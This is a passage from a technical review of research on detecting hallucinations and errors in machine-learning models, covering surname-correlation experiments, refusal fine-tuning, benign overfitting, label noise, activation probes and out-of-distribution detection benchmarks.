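Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained small language models on biographies of invented people. They generated 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. They trained the models on 50 differently worded texts about each of roughly 10,000 people, then taught them to answer questions using 30 question-and-answer pairs about each of the first 5,000. They kept the remaining people for testing. Since they made up every fact, the training text contains no mistakes.

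They then tied surnames to attributes by assigning each surname a value, such as a particular birth city. A person gets their surname's value with probability ρ, and otherwise gets a value drawn at random from the full list. The surname therefore doesn't help predict the attribute at ρ = 0 and fully determines it at ρ = 1. Real text has similar patterns, such as the link between surnames ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces.

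As an invented example, suppose there are 200 possible cities, the surname Orlikov goes with Kazan, and someone asks for the birthplace of Lena Ruth Orlikov, who does not appear in the training text. At ρ = 0, a model that has learned the statistics of the data perfectly gives each city a probability of 1/200. At ρ = 0.9, it gives Kazan 0.9 + 0.1/200, or about 0.90, and each other city 0.0005. The table compares these cases with a person from the training text whose city the model has memorized with 99% confidence.

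| | Memorized person | New person, ρ = 0 | New person, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | 0.11 | 5.30 | 0.85 |

At ρ = 0, almost any threshold separates the memorized answer from the guess. At ρ = 0.9, the memorized answer has probability 0.99 and the guess has 0.90, and a real model's confidence varies enough from person to person that the two groups would overlap. Repeated guesses would also mostly agree, since nine in ten would be "Kazan".

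Whether "Kazan" is an error depends on the definition of an error. Wang and colleagues count any answer about a person outside the training text as a hallucination, the usual term for a plausible statement that a language model produces without support. But if Orlikov existed and her birthplace came from the same process as everyone else's, "Kazan" would have a 90% chance of being right, and a confidence of 90% would be perfectly calibrated. The model would be wrong about the 10% of people like her who were born in other cities. It would be as confident in those answers as in its correct ones, so among new people its confidence would rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. The experiment with invented people therefore tests whether a score can separate memorized facts from guesses, which is related to separating right answers from wrong ones but is a different task.

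### Detecting the guesses

For the test, Wang and colleagues created new people by changing the middle names of 2,000 people from the training text. A question about a new person differs only in the middle name from a question about the original person, so most similarity scores would rate it as very close to the training data.

They compared five detectors. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found the words of its own answer:

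perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of N tokens. If the city is a single token, the perplexity is 200 for the new person at ρ = 0, 1.11 for the new person at ρ = 0.9, and 1.01 for the memorized one. Two other detectors use the entropy of the next-token probabilities, one of them within a sliding window of text. The attention score comes from the network's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. Finally, a linear probe learns to recognise hallucinations from the model's internal activations.

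Some of the detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROC dropped sharply as ρ rose, and at ρ = 0.9 most no longer had reasonable precision. The share of hallucinations they caught at a 5% false-alarm rate also fell. The probe's decline is the most informative, because a probe can use information in the activations that is missing from the output probabilities. As ρ rose, the models' answers about new people increasingly matched the values assigned to those people's surnames, as expected if the models were guessing from the surname pattern.

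These models were trained from scratch only on biographies. To check whether the result was peculiar to such models, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with SmolLM2-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that had already learned ordinary language. They had another model rewrite the biographies to sound more natural, then continued SmolLM2's training on a mixture of these biographies and web text. The detectors again had low precision at high ρ.

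The planted pattern can also be in a question's wording instead of its content. In another experiment, questions about a person's profession tended to use one fixed template. Perplexity had an AUROC of about 1.0 without this correlation, but its AUROC fell sharply as the correlation grew stronger. Most of the other detectors also got worse.

### Training a model to decline

A model whose confidence cannot separate guesses from memorized facts might still learn to decline questions it has no facts for. Refusal fine-tuning tries to teach this by adding questions about unfamiliar people to the training examples, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. Wang and colleagues made these examples 12% of the fine-tuning data, then asked the model about 5,000 people from the biographies and 5,000 new people. They drew the new people's names from the same distribution, so that the model could not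 identify them by unusual names.

As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about new people. They refused more questions about people in the biographies, which accounted for almost all of the drop in correct answers about them. A likely explanation is that a strong surname pattern makes the two groups hard for the models to tell apart, so fine-tuning trains them to refuse some questions and answer others that are almost the same. A stricter or looser refusal policy would not explain both changes, because it would move the two refusal rates in the same direction.

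Wang and colleagues tested models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters and found a similar decline at every size, although larger models might be expected to memorize individuals more firmly and depend less on surnames. These sizes span only a tenfold range, however, and the models people use today are far larger. Even without a planted pattern (ρ = 0), learning to refuse questions about one attribute did not carry over to the others in this setup.

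### Why a model that generalizes is confident in its guesses

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of the problem. Each input is a point on a sphere, and each label is +1 or −1. In one part of the sphere 99% of the labels are +1, and in another part 99% are −1. Together these two correlation regions cover a share of the sphere close to ρ, and they stand for the surnames that predict a birthplace. In the rest, the noisy region, labels are coin flips, so a model can get them right only by memorizing them. The average label f*(x) is therefore

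- 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the first correlation region
- −0.98 in the second
- 0 in the noisy region.

The model outputs a number f(x). Its sign is the answer and its size, |f(x)|, is the confidence. A guard treats the answer as a hallucination if |f(x)| is below a threshold τ. Wang and colleagues want the model to be confident on every training example and selective, meaning that it learns some of the correlations but not all.

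The model is kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the labels of the training examples according to their similarity to the input. A function called the kernel measures the similarity. The method chooses the f that minimizes

(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

The first term is the error on the N training examples, and the second penalizes complicated functions, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The confidence on training examples and on new inputs then depends on the settings:

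| Setting | Noisy region: training example | Noisy region: new input | Correlation regions: training example | Correlation regions: new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel, λ above zero | about 0 | about 0 | about 0.98 | about 0.98 |
| Very narrow kernel, tiny λ | about 1 | 0 | about 1 | 0 |
| Exact fit that still generalizes | 1 | about 0 | 1 | about 0.98 |

With an ordinary kernel and a penalty, the prediction approaches the average label as the data grow. The model averages out the coin flips rather than memorizing them, so the guard rejects even training examples in the noisy region. In the correlation regions, the model is equally confident on training examples and new inputs.

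The second row describes a model that only memorizes. Its kernel is so much narrower than the gaps between training examples that each example affects only the prediction at its own location. The prediction there is the label multiplied by Ψ(0)/(Ψ(0) + λN), where Ψ(0) is the kernel's value at distance zero. With Ψ(0) = 1 and λN = 0.01, for example, the confidence is 0.99. The prediction is exactly zero almost everywhere else. A guard can recognise every new input, but the model cannot predict the label for any of them, even where the label is 99% predictable.

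The third row, the subject of the main theorem, seems to combine both advantages. Under some conditions, a model can reproduce every training label, including the noisy ones, and still predict new cases almost as well as possible, which is called benign overfitting. One way to achieve this is to add a very narrow spike to a smooth kernel. The smooth part learns the general pattern, and the spike bends the function through each training label without changing it much nearby.

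If the model generalizes this well, the average gap between f and f* shrinks to zero as the data grow. When the average gap is small, few inputs can have a large one. If the average is 0.01, at most a tenth of inputs can have a gap of 0.1 or more. So f must be close to f* on almost all inputs, and in the correlation regions f* is 0.98 or −0.98. A guard with any fixed threshold below 0.98 will therefore accept new inputs there. This step does not depend on the kernel and applies to any method whose predictions come this close to the average label.

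The theorem does not completely rule out a guard. The exactly fitted model has a confidence of 1 on training examples and about 0.98 on new inputs, so with enough data a threshold of 0.99 would separate them. But this guard would reject answers that are right 99% of the time. Someone who cares about accuracy could reasonably accept those answers, and the confident errors are the remaining 1%. The theorem is a stronger argument against using a model's confidence to tell whether it has learned a particular fact or inferred it from a pattern.

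Wang and colleagues extend the result to neural networks using the known fact that, in the limit of infinite width, training a network amounts to kernel regression. They also trained an ordinary fully connected network on the sphere problem, and the AUROC of its confidence fell steadily as the correlation regions grew.

Benign overfitting is a strong assumption because it requires that fitting noisy labels does almost no harm on other inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that with common kernels in a fixed number of dimensions, the harm does not vanish as the amount of data grows. Mallinar and colleagues (2022) call overfitting "tempered" when the harm stays limited and "catastrophic" when it does not. An earlier experiment measured how much wrong labels harm image classifiers.

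### Wrong labels reappear in the predictions

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled 30% of the dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set as cats. They trained a ResNet, a standard image network, until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. On the test set it classified roughly 30% of the dogs as cats, and the other classes were unaffected.

The result is odd because most of the training dogs still had the right label. With 30% of the labels wrong, a classifier does best by calling every dog a dog, which would give almost no errors of this kind. In another test, Nakkiran and Bansal varied the share of wrong labels in one class from zero to 100%. An ideal classifier would switch from the right class to the wrong one when the share passed one half. Instead, the network's share of wrong answers roughly matched the share of wrong labels over the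 whole range.

The errors also stayed within the mislabelled group even when that group was not a separate class. Nakkiran and Bansal reduced the ten classes to two, animals and objects, and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, so only about 3% of all training labels were wrong. The network had never received the label "cat", but it misclassified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects and made few additional mistakes on other animals. Its poor performance on cats would have been hard to detect from its average accuracy.

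Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that the predictions depend on nearby training examples. They prove a version of the effect for the simplest such method, which copies the label of the nearest training example. If 30% of the training dogs are labelled "cat", this method will label about 30% of test dogs "cat". The label-error term of the distance bound accounts for these errors, since test inputs near a mislabelled example receive its wrong label.

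The effect requires a network that can distinguish the affected group. A simpler fully connected network that could not tell cats from dogs did not confine its errors to the cats. The effect also largely disappears if training stops before the network fits the wrong labels. Combining the votes of many separately trained networks helps too, as long as the wrong labels are in the minority, because most of the networks will then classify a given dog correctly. If 70% of the dogs were labeled "cat", the vote would classify nearly all of them as cats.

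Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only the predicted classes, so their experiments show errors on inputs that resemble the training data but not whether the networks were confident in them. They also report preliminary evidence that networks trained on fresh samples of the data would disagree about individual dogs in proportion to the wrong labels. If each network independently called a dog a cat 30% of the time, two networks would disagree about 42% of the dogs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and a guard could use that disagreement as a warning. Disagreement would provide no such warning if the wrong labels were systematic, as in the earlier example of the moles.

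### Misleading associations in existing language models

Researchers who plant a pattern or a wrong label and change nothing else can show that it causes errors, but not how common that cause is in practice. Wang and colleagues chose ρ = 0.9, and nobody knows how many associations in ordinary text are that strong, or how often people ask about the exceptions.

To look for the same effect outside the laboratory, Wang and colleagues put questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, to four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. In this test a hallucination is an answer that is actually wrong. There is no ρ to adjust, so they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and measured how often the things named in the question and in that answer appear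 in the same articles:

J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention at least one)

If 100 articles mention both and 1,000 mention at least one, J is 0.1. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by J.

As co-occurrence rose, models stated higher confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ten answers agreed more often. That alone could be harmless, because an answer closely associated with the question may also be more likely to be right. But for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, the two models whose internals were examined, every detector also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the group with the highest co-occurrence, most detectors were barely better than chance.

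One question asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In Wikipedia, J between "computer scientist" and the Association is 0.0785, about eight times J between "computer scientist" and the Academy (0.0099). Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the general link between computer scientists and the Association. However, J with Adve's own name is also higher for the Association (0.0006) than for the Academy (0.0002), so her profession may not be the whole explanation.

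Like other Wikipedia counts, co-occurrence is only a proxy, since two names can share an article for many reasons. More importantly, J is high for many sound associations, such as the one between France and Paris. J measures how strongly the answer is tied to the question, whereas ρ described a pattern that the researchers knew was useless for identifying an individual. The five groups of questions may also differ in difficulty, subject or how popular the wrong answers are, and any of these could affect detection.

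*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that published detection scores partly reflect cues in the question, which a detector can use without any information about what the model has learned. For example, a detector might flag all questions on an obscure topic. If such cues are weaker in questions with high co-occurrence, detection would be less accurate on those questions for a reason unrelated to spurious correlations.

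Removing a cue from the input gives stronger evidence that a model relies on it than comparing different questions does. In *Seeing What's Not There*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. They used GPT-4 and an object detector to find visual cues that the models associate with an object but that are not part of it. Removing the cues made the models less accurate at recognising the object. When the object was absent, the cues made the models more than ten times as likely to report it. Existing models evidently rely on associations that nobody planted, but the researchers searched for these cues, so the tenfold figure does not show how often ordinary images contain them.

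## Experiments that train a model to predict its own errors

Researchers can record how well a model answers thousands of questions and train it to predict the results, instead of relying on a signal it already produces. Yax and colleagues did this in September 2026 with ten open-weight language models, then measured how the learned confidence changed with distance from the training questions. Their results are the strongest direct evidence that confidence can follow correctness near training data. However, the training data here are the questions used to teach the models to estimate their own accuracy, not the text from which they learned medicine or arithmetic.

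### Ten models and five sets of questions

The models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters. (The paper gives the maximum as 9 billion, but it lists Microsoft's phi-4, which has 14 billion.) The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions on academic subjects), MedMCQA (about 120,000 on medicine) and MATH. Yax and colleagues generated the 120,000 sums in MATH, which is unrelated to the well-known benchmark of the same name. MMLU-Pro and MATH each come in a four-option and a ten-option version, making five datasets in total.

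Yax and colleagues split each dataset by topic, so that no topic was in both the training and the test questions. In MedMCQA, for example, the test questions are about ophthalmology, physiology and skin, and the training questions are about other fields. In MATH, the test questions are multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training questions include additions with one-digit numbers and multiplications with longer ones. The training and test questions are therefore much more alike in MATH than in MedMCQA.

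A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures only how concentrated the probabilities are. In the earlier four-option example, the model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the others, so its accuracy is 0.01. The entropy is about 0.168, so the consistency is 1 − 0.168 / ln 4 ≈ 0.88. If the 97% were on the correct option, the accuracy would be 0.97 but the consistency would still be 0.88, so a confidence signal that follows consistency would have the same value in both cases.

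Yax and colleagues attached a linear probe to each model's last layer and trained the probe and model together to predict the original model's accuracy from only the question and its options. The modified model can no longer answer questions, so it is in effect a second model that predicts the accuracy of the first.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the test questions, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the probe's correlation with accuracy was 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. Some of the improvement may come from the change of method, because the untrained models had to write a percentage within five tokens and were asked for it without the conversational formatting that several of them normally use.

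### Confidence that follows consistency

A correlation of 0.73 still allows large errors. On the medical test questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B, a model from Alibaba, correlated at 0.81 with accuracy but at 0.94 with consistency. Its confidence was about right when the model nearly always chose the correct option, but far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. The confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

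On the four-option MATH questions, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Its confidence was low even on questions that it consistently got wrong. The other models showed a similar contrast. On average, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher than with consistency on MATH, and 0.12 lower on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA.

Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets to check whether models judge themselves well on arithmetic regardless of what they trained on. The confidence of models trained on MATH followed accuracy on MATH, but followed consistency on academic and medical questions. The confidence of models trained on academic or medical questions followed consistency on every dataset, including MATH. A model therefore needs to have trained on similar questions for its confidence to follow accuracy on arithmetic.

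### The effect of distance

For single questions, Yax and colleagues compared the two signals using the quantity

Δe = |accuracy − confidence| − |consistency − confidence|

which is negative when confidence is closer to accuracy and positive when it is closer to consistency. In the example with 97% on a wrong option, a confidence of 0.85 gives Δe = 0.84 − 0.03 = 0.81. A confidence of 0.05, which would be a useful warning, gives 0.04 − 0.83 = −0.79.

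They calculated Δe and the mean cosine distance to the 100 nearest training questions for each of the 38,581 test questions and each of the five training sets. The correlation between distance and Δe was 0.49. Confidence was closer to accuracy for test questions that were similar to the training questions, and closer to consistency for those that were less similar.

Distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation in Δe (0.49²). Even this may overstate its role, because 24,000 of the test questions are from MATH, the dataset whose training and test questions are most alike, so the correlation partly reflects a difference between arithmetic and the other questions. Accuracy on arithmetic may also be unusually easy to predict, since it depends largely on the operation and the size of the numbers, which are visible in the question.

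The calculation also leaves out errors that only one model makes, because Yax and colleagues averaged accuracy, consistency and confidence over all ten models before computing Δe. If nine models put 97% on the correct option and the tenth puts 97% on a wrong one, the average accuracy is 0.87 and the average consistency is 0.88, so Δe is close to zero whatever the confidence. The test is therefore mainly informative about errors that many models share.

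Closeness to the training questions was also not enough to make confidence track accuracy. When Yax and colleagues attached the probe to the middle of the network and repeated the training, the correlation between distance and Δe fell to 0.07. Confidence still tracked consistency on the academic and medical questions, but on MATH it tracked accuracy barely better than consistency. The second half of the network seems to be necessary for predicting accuracy on familiar questions.

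The way accuracy tracking develops suggests that it depends on something like memory. Early in training, confidence followed consistency on both the training and the test questions. After repeated passes through the academic and medical questions, confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test topics. Yax and colleagues call this "implicit contamination", by analogy with test answers that leak into a model's training data. The model learns how well it did on particular questions and applies the result to similar ones, which an outsider with the same records could also do.

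On questions similar to its training questions, the learned confidence works much like the local-fit scores described earlier, which measure a model's accuracy on neighbouring examples. It should also be less reliable when a model does well on one question and badly on a very similar one.

### Errors in estimated camera positions

In a different task, a probe can also find errors that a model's own confidence misses. The network VGGT uses photographs of a scene to estimate its three-dimensional shape and the position of each camera. It outputs a confidence for every point in the scene but none for the camera positions. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (October 2026) tested whether a probe could use VGGT's internal features to detect when those positions are wrong.

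Srinivasan and Nordström tested VGGT on HardMatch, a set of deliberately difficult pairs of photographs, such as an aerial and a ground view of the same gate. If VGGT estimates the camera positions correctly, the match for each point in one photograph must lie on a particular line in the other. Annotators had marked about 11 matching points per pair, and Srinivasan and Nordström counted a pair as a failure when the median distance between the points and their lines exceeded 50 pixels. VGGT failed on 35% of the 903 pairs.

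A linear probe trained to predict these failures from VGGT's late layers had an AUROC of 0.935 on categories of photographs that it had not trained on, compared with 0.797 for VGGT's confidence. Among the half of the pairs on which VGGT was most confident, 12.2% were failures, and the AUROC was 0.900 for the probe and 0.699 for VGGT's confidence. A guard that accepted half of the pairs would have a risk of 3.8% if it used the probe and 12.4% if it used VGGT's confidence.

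This comparison is somewhat unfair to VGGT, whose confidence concerns points in the scene and not cameras. But Srinivasan and Nordström also trained a classifier on everything VGGT outputs, using the same failure labels, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.777. The probe evidently used information that the outputs lack. Probing the layers that process each photograph separately gave an AUROC of at most 0.652, but the AUROC rose abruptly from 0.69 to 0.93 within four of the middle blocks that combine the two views. Srinivasan and Nordström suggest that the features in these blocks retain evidence that the two views do not fit together, and that the part of the network that outputs the camera positions discards it.

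The probe's success depended on the kind of error it had trained on. Without retraining, it scored 0.975 on large rotation errors in photographs of landmarks, although there were only 22 such errors. On indoor scenes, nearly all of VGGT's large errors were about the direction the camera had moved, usually over a very short distance. The same probe scored 0.442 on these scenes, slightly worse than chance, while a probe trained on indoor scenes scored 0.910. The features contained signs of both kinds of error, but the first probe had learned to use only one. The study does not measure how close the photographs are to VGGT's training data, so it is evidence about confident errors in general, not specifically about in-region errors.

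### Tracing stated confidence to training documents

Another problem with stated confidence is that a language model learns to write "90%" from text, and much of the text that expresses certainty has nothing to do with the question at hand. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (January 2026), Xia, Schoenegger and Roth tried to identify the documents that influence such statements. They studied 11 versions of the OLMo and Llama models, for which at least part of the training data is public.

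Each model answered a question and then stated the probability that its answer was right. Xia and colleagues retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. To estimate a document's influence, they compared the change to the model that would make the document more probable with the change that would make the whole exchange more probable. The document received a higher influence score when the two changes were more similar.

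They then compared every document of the first kind with every document of the second. The documents about the subject had the higher score in about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B (0.78 times for each time they had the lower one), 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B and 54% for OLMo-7B. When the question was "What genre is Foxy Brown?", some of the most influential documents for OLMo-7B were related to the request for a probability only through words such as "confidence". A question can therefore be close to many training documents while the model's confidence in its answer depends more on documents about other subjects.

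The evidence is suggestive at best. When Xia and colleagues removed the stated probability from the calculation, the ratio for OLMo2-13B hardly changed (0.75 instead of 0.78). They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the ratio mostly reflects the wording of the request rather than why the model chose one number over another. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the documents. Influence scores of this type are sometimes poor predictors of the effect of retraining.

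### Whether confident errors are detectable from inside

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model's internal signals may not reveal errors it makes with high consistency. Training text contains falsehoods, and a model may learn a falsehood as firmly as a fact, with the same internal signal for both. In their own MATH result, the trained confidence was low on sums that the model consistently got wrong. This does not necessarily contradict their suggestion, because the model had trained on its graded results for similar sums, and those grades came from outside the model.

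Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this view in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They had two language models complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as one about the city where Barack Obama was born. For each wrong answer, they blocked information from the subject's name and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as driven by a learned association. "Chicago" would be an example, since it often appears alongside Obama's name.

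In LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the last token's activations separated correct answers from association-driven errors with an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. The probability the model gave its answer scored 0.49 on association-driven errors, no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, and that a wrong association looks much like a fact in them. This agrees with the surname experiments, in which a probe also got worse as the misleading pattern grew stronger. Association-driven errors were also more common on familiar subjects, making up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest.

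An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, however, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) obtained better results on a related kind of error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 answers to each question in addition to the model's standard answer, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same wrong meaning. A score based on how much the sampled answers differ in meaning was at best slightly better than chance on these errors, with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached 0.75 to 0.86. They did better on errors that varied between samples (0.86 to 0.96), so self-consistent errors are harder to detect, but they can still be partly detected from the model's activations.

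When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, the range for self-consistent errors fell to 0.69 to 0.79. This fits the finding that confidence estimates work best on questions similar to those used to train them. When training and testing used the same dataset, adding a probe on a second language model's activations as it processed the same answer raised the range to 0.81 to 0.93. The second model's activations therefore contain some of the missing information. Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B, for example, repeated only 9.6% of those made by Qwen2.5-14B.

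The most encouraging results concern mathematical reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 100 problems and tested it on 200 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe distinguished right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. In *Not One Belief*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the direction in a model's activations that predicts accuracy is almost at right angles to the direction associated with its stated confidence, which may help explain why a probe can detect errors that stated confidence barely reflects.

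For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 0.74 rather than 0.95. A probe can also score well by recognising hard problems without detecting anything wrong with a particular solution. Yuan and colleagues found that wrong solutions had higher error scores than right solutions to the same problem, so difficulty does not fully explain the probe's performance. But when they used the probe to pick one of 12 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, its choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer.

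In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes on two small models' activations predicted whether the models would answer questions from the MATH benchmark correctly, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85, before the models had written anything. A classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.76 to 0.77.

A probe that works on new subjects does not necessarily detect errors either. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions and found that they also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, though not reliably on mathematical reasoning. If the probes followed consistency, that could explain the apparent conflict with Yax and colleagues' finding that accuracy tracking does not carry over to new subjects. Consistent answers are usually right, so such a probe would predict success on new subjects while missing the consistent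 errors.

A clear internal sign of a mistake may not predict an error in the model's final answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic. Their probes detected the inserted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

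Results also depend on how researchers train the probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (October 2026) sorted wrong solutions by restarting the model from many points in each one. Some were near misses, in which the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested. In others, it could have done so only until a particular step. A probe trained on whether final answers were right was more confident in solutions of the second kind. It gave 81% of them at least an even chance of being correct, compared with 47% of the near misses. Its overall AUROC was 0.81, only slightly better than the 0.77 of a classifier that used features of the written text.

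A second probe on the same activations was trained partly on how often the restarted solutions succeeded. It reversed the order, scoring the solutions with a fatal step lower than the near misses. The two probes differed in several other ways, so Subhnil and colleagues cannot attribute the reversal to the training labels alone. But when one probe misses a type of error, a different probe may still find signs of it in the same activations.

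## Image classifiers: detecting unusual inputs compared with detecting errors

A guard for an image classifier can reject photographs that look unlike the classifier's training data, or it can reject predictions that are likely to be wrong. For years, researchers mostly tested guards on the first task, though they gave the second as the reason for their work. Since 2022, several large comparisons have tested the same scores on both tasks, and a score that does well on one often does poorly on the other.

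### The best rule for each task

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, set out the best possible rule for each task. A guard against errors should accept a prediction if the most probable class has a probability of at least 1 − c, where c is the cost of rejecting an input as a fraction of the cost of an error. If rejecting a photograph costs a tenth as much as misclassifying it, the guard should accept predictions that are at least 90% likely to be right. A guard against unusual inputs should accept an input x if

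p(x | ordinary) / p(x | unusual) > (1 − π) / π

Here p(x | ordinary) is the density of ordinary inputs at x, p(x | unusual) is the density of unusual ones, and π is the share of all inputs that are ordinary. The classes do not appear in this rule. Nobody can apply either rule exactly, because the true probabilities are unknown, and the second rule also requires the density of inputs that nobody has seen yet.

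A small example shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose each input is a single number and two equally common classes follow bell curves centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Input | Density of ordinary inputs | Probability of the likelier class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 99.97% |
| 8 | 0.000000003 | almost 100% |

An input of 0 is fairly common, with a density about a quarter of that at the centre of a class, but any answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. An input of 8 almost never occurs in either class, yet a classifier trained only on these two classes will give its answer a confidence close to 1. If the input belongs to a third class, that answer is wrong. Softmax confidence is lowest at 0, so it catches errors where the classes overlap, while a density score catches inputs from elsewhere because it is lower at 8 than at 0.

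### How many errors a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss

Guérin and colleagues asked how much safety a flawless detector of unusual inputs would provide. They used three collections of ordinary images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each collection with nine sets of unusual images and tested two networks on each of the 27 pairings, for a total of 54 experiments. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the test photographs, and three contained adversarial images, which have small alterations designed to make a network fail.

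Guérin and colleagues knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a detector that rejects every unusual image and accepts every ordinary one. They measured its recall of errors, the share of the network's wrong predictions that it rejects. Median recall was below 0.93 even for images from new classes, all of which the network misclassifies and the detector rejects. The detector missed the network's errors on ordinary images because it accepts all of those images. Recall was lower still for the altered and adversarial images.

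These figures depend heavily on how many unusual images the test contains. The CIFAR-10 network from the earlier brightness example makes about 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary test photographs. The table shows how the perfect detector's recall changes with the number of images added from new classes.

| New-class images added | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Recall of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
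| 10,000 | 10,000 | 630 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 630 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 100 | 630 | 0.14 |

The detector accepts the same 630 errors each time, and the risk among accepted predictions is always 6.3%. We can therefore learn little from a recall of 0.93 about a classifier that rarely receives inputs from a new class, since nearly all of its errors are in-region.

With altered photographs, the perfect detector also rejects many correct predictions. If a test of the same network contains 10,000 ordinary photographs and 10,000 brightened by a factor of three, the detector rejects 4,480 incorrect predictions, for a recall of 0.88, but also 5,520 correct ones.

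Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking changed between catching errors and catching unusual inputs. Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the feature values of the training data and rejects whatever falls outside, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no clear lead at catching unusual inputs. A developer who chose a detector by its score on unusual inputs could easily pick the wrong one for catching errors.

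### Distance compared with softmax confidence

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts, a benchmark that scores many methods by how well they catch errors under different conditions. Each of its six image collections has an ordinary test set. The other test sets contain corrupted images, new classes, or new subclasses, such as a dog breed missing from training data that included other breeds. They tested small convolutional networks and a larger vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

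The table gives some of the vision transformer's results for softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance, measured as AURC multiplied by 1,000. A value of 14.2 means that the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all coverage levels, is 1.42%.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
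| CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), ordinary | 86.1 | 188 |
| iWildCam, new species | 267 | 360 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 4.02 | 5.21 |
| SVHN, new digits | 147 | 124 |

Softmax confidence had a lower AURC than distance on all six ordinary test sets. Distance did better on several sets of new classes, though not on the new species in iWildCam. In the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out the ordinary images that the network misclassified, so a method gained nothing by catching ordinary errors.

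The gap on iWildCam may be smaller than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, the AURC of softmax confidence for a vision transformer on the ordinary iWildCam images is 177, not 86.1. If 177 is correct, distance would be only slightly worse than softmax confidence. Softmax confidence still does better on the other five collections.

Methods designed to catch errors also performed poorly. On the ordinary iWildCam images with a convolutional network, for example, ConfidNet had a worse AURC than plain softmax confidence (143 versus 62.3). Jaeger and colleagues found no method that beat the softmax scores across a realistic range of failures.

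The rounding fault mentioned earlier can hide this result. The top probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds all the others by about 17 with 32-bit numbers, or about 37 with 64-bit numbers. Distances have no such upper limit, so the fault puts only softmax confidence at a disadvantage.

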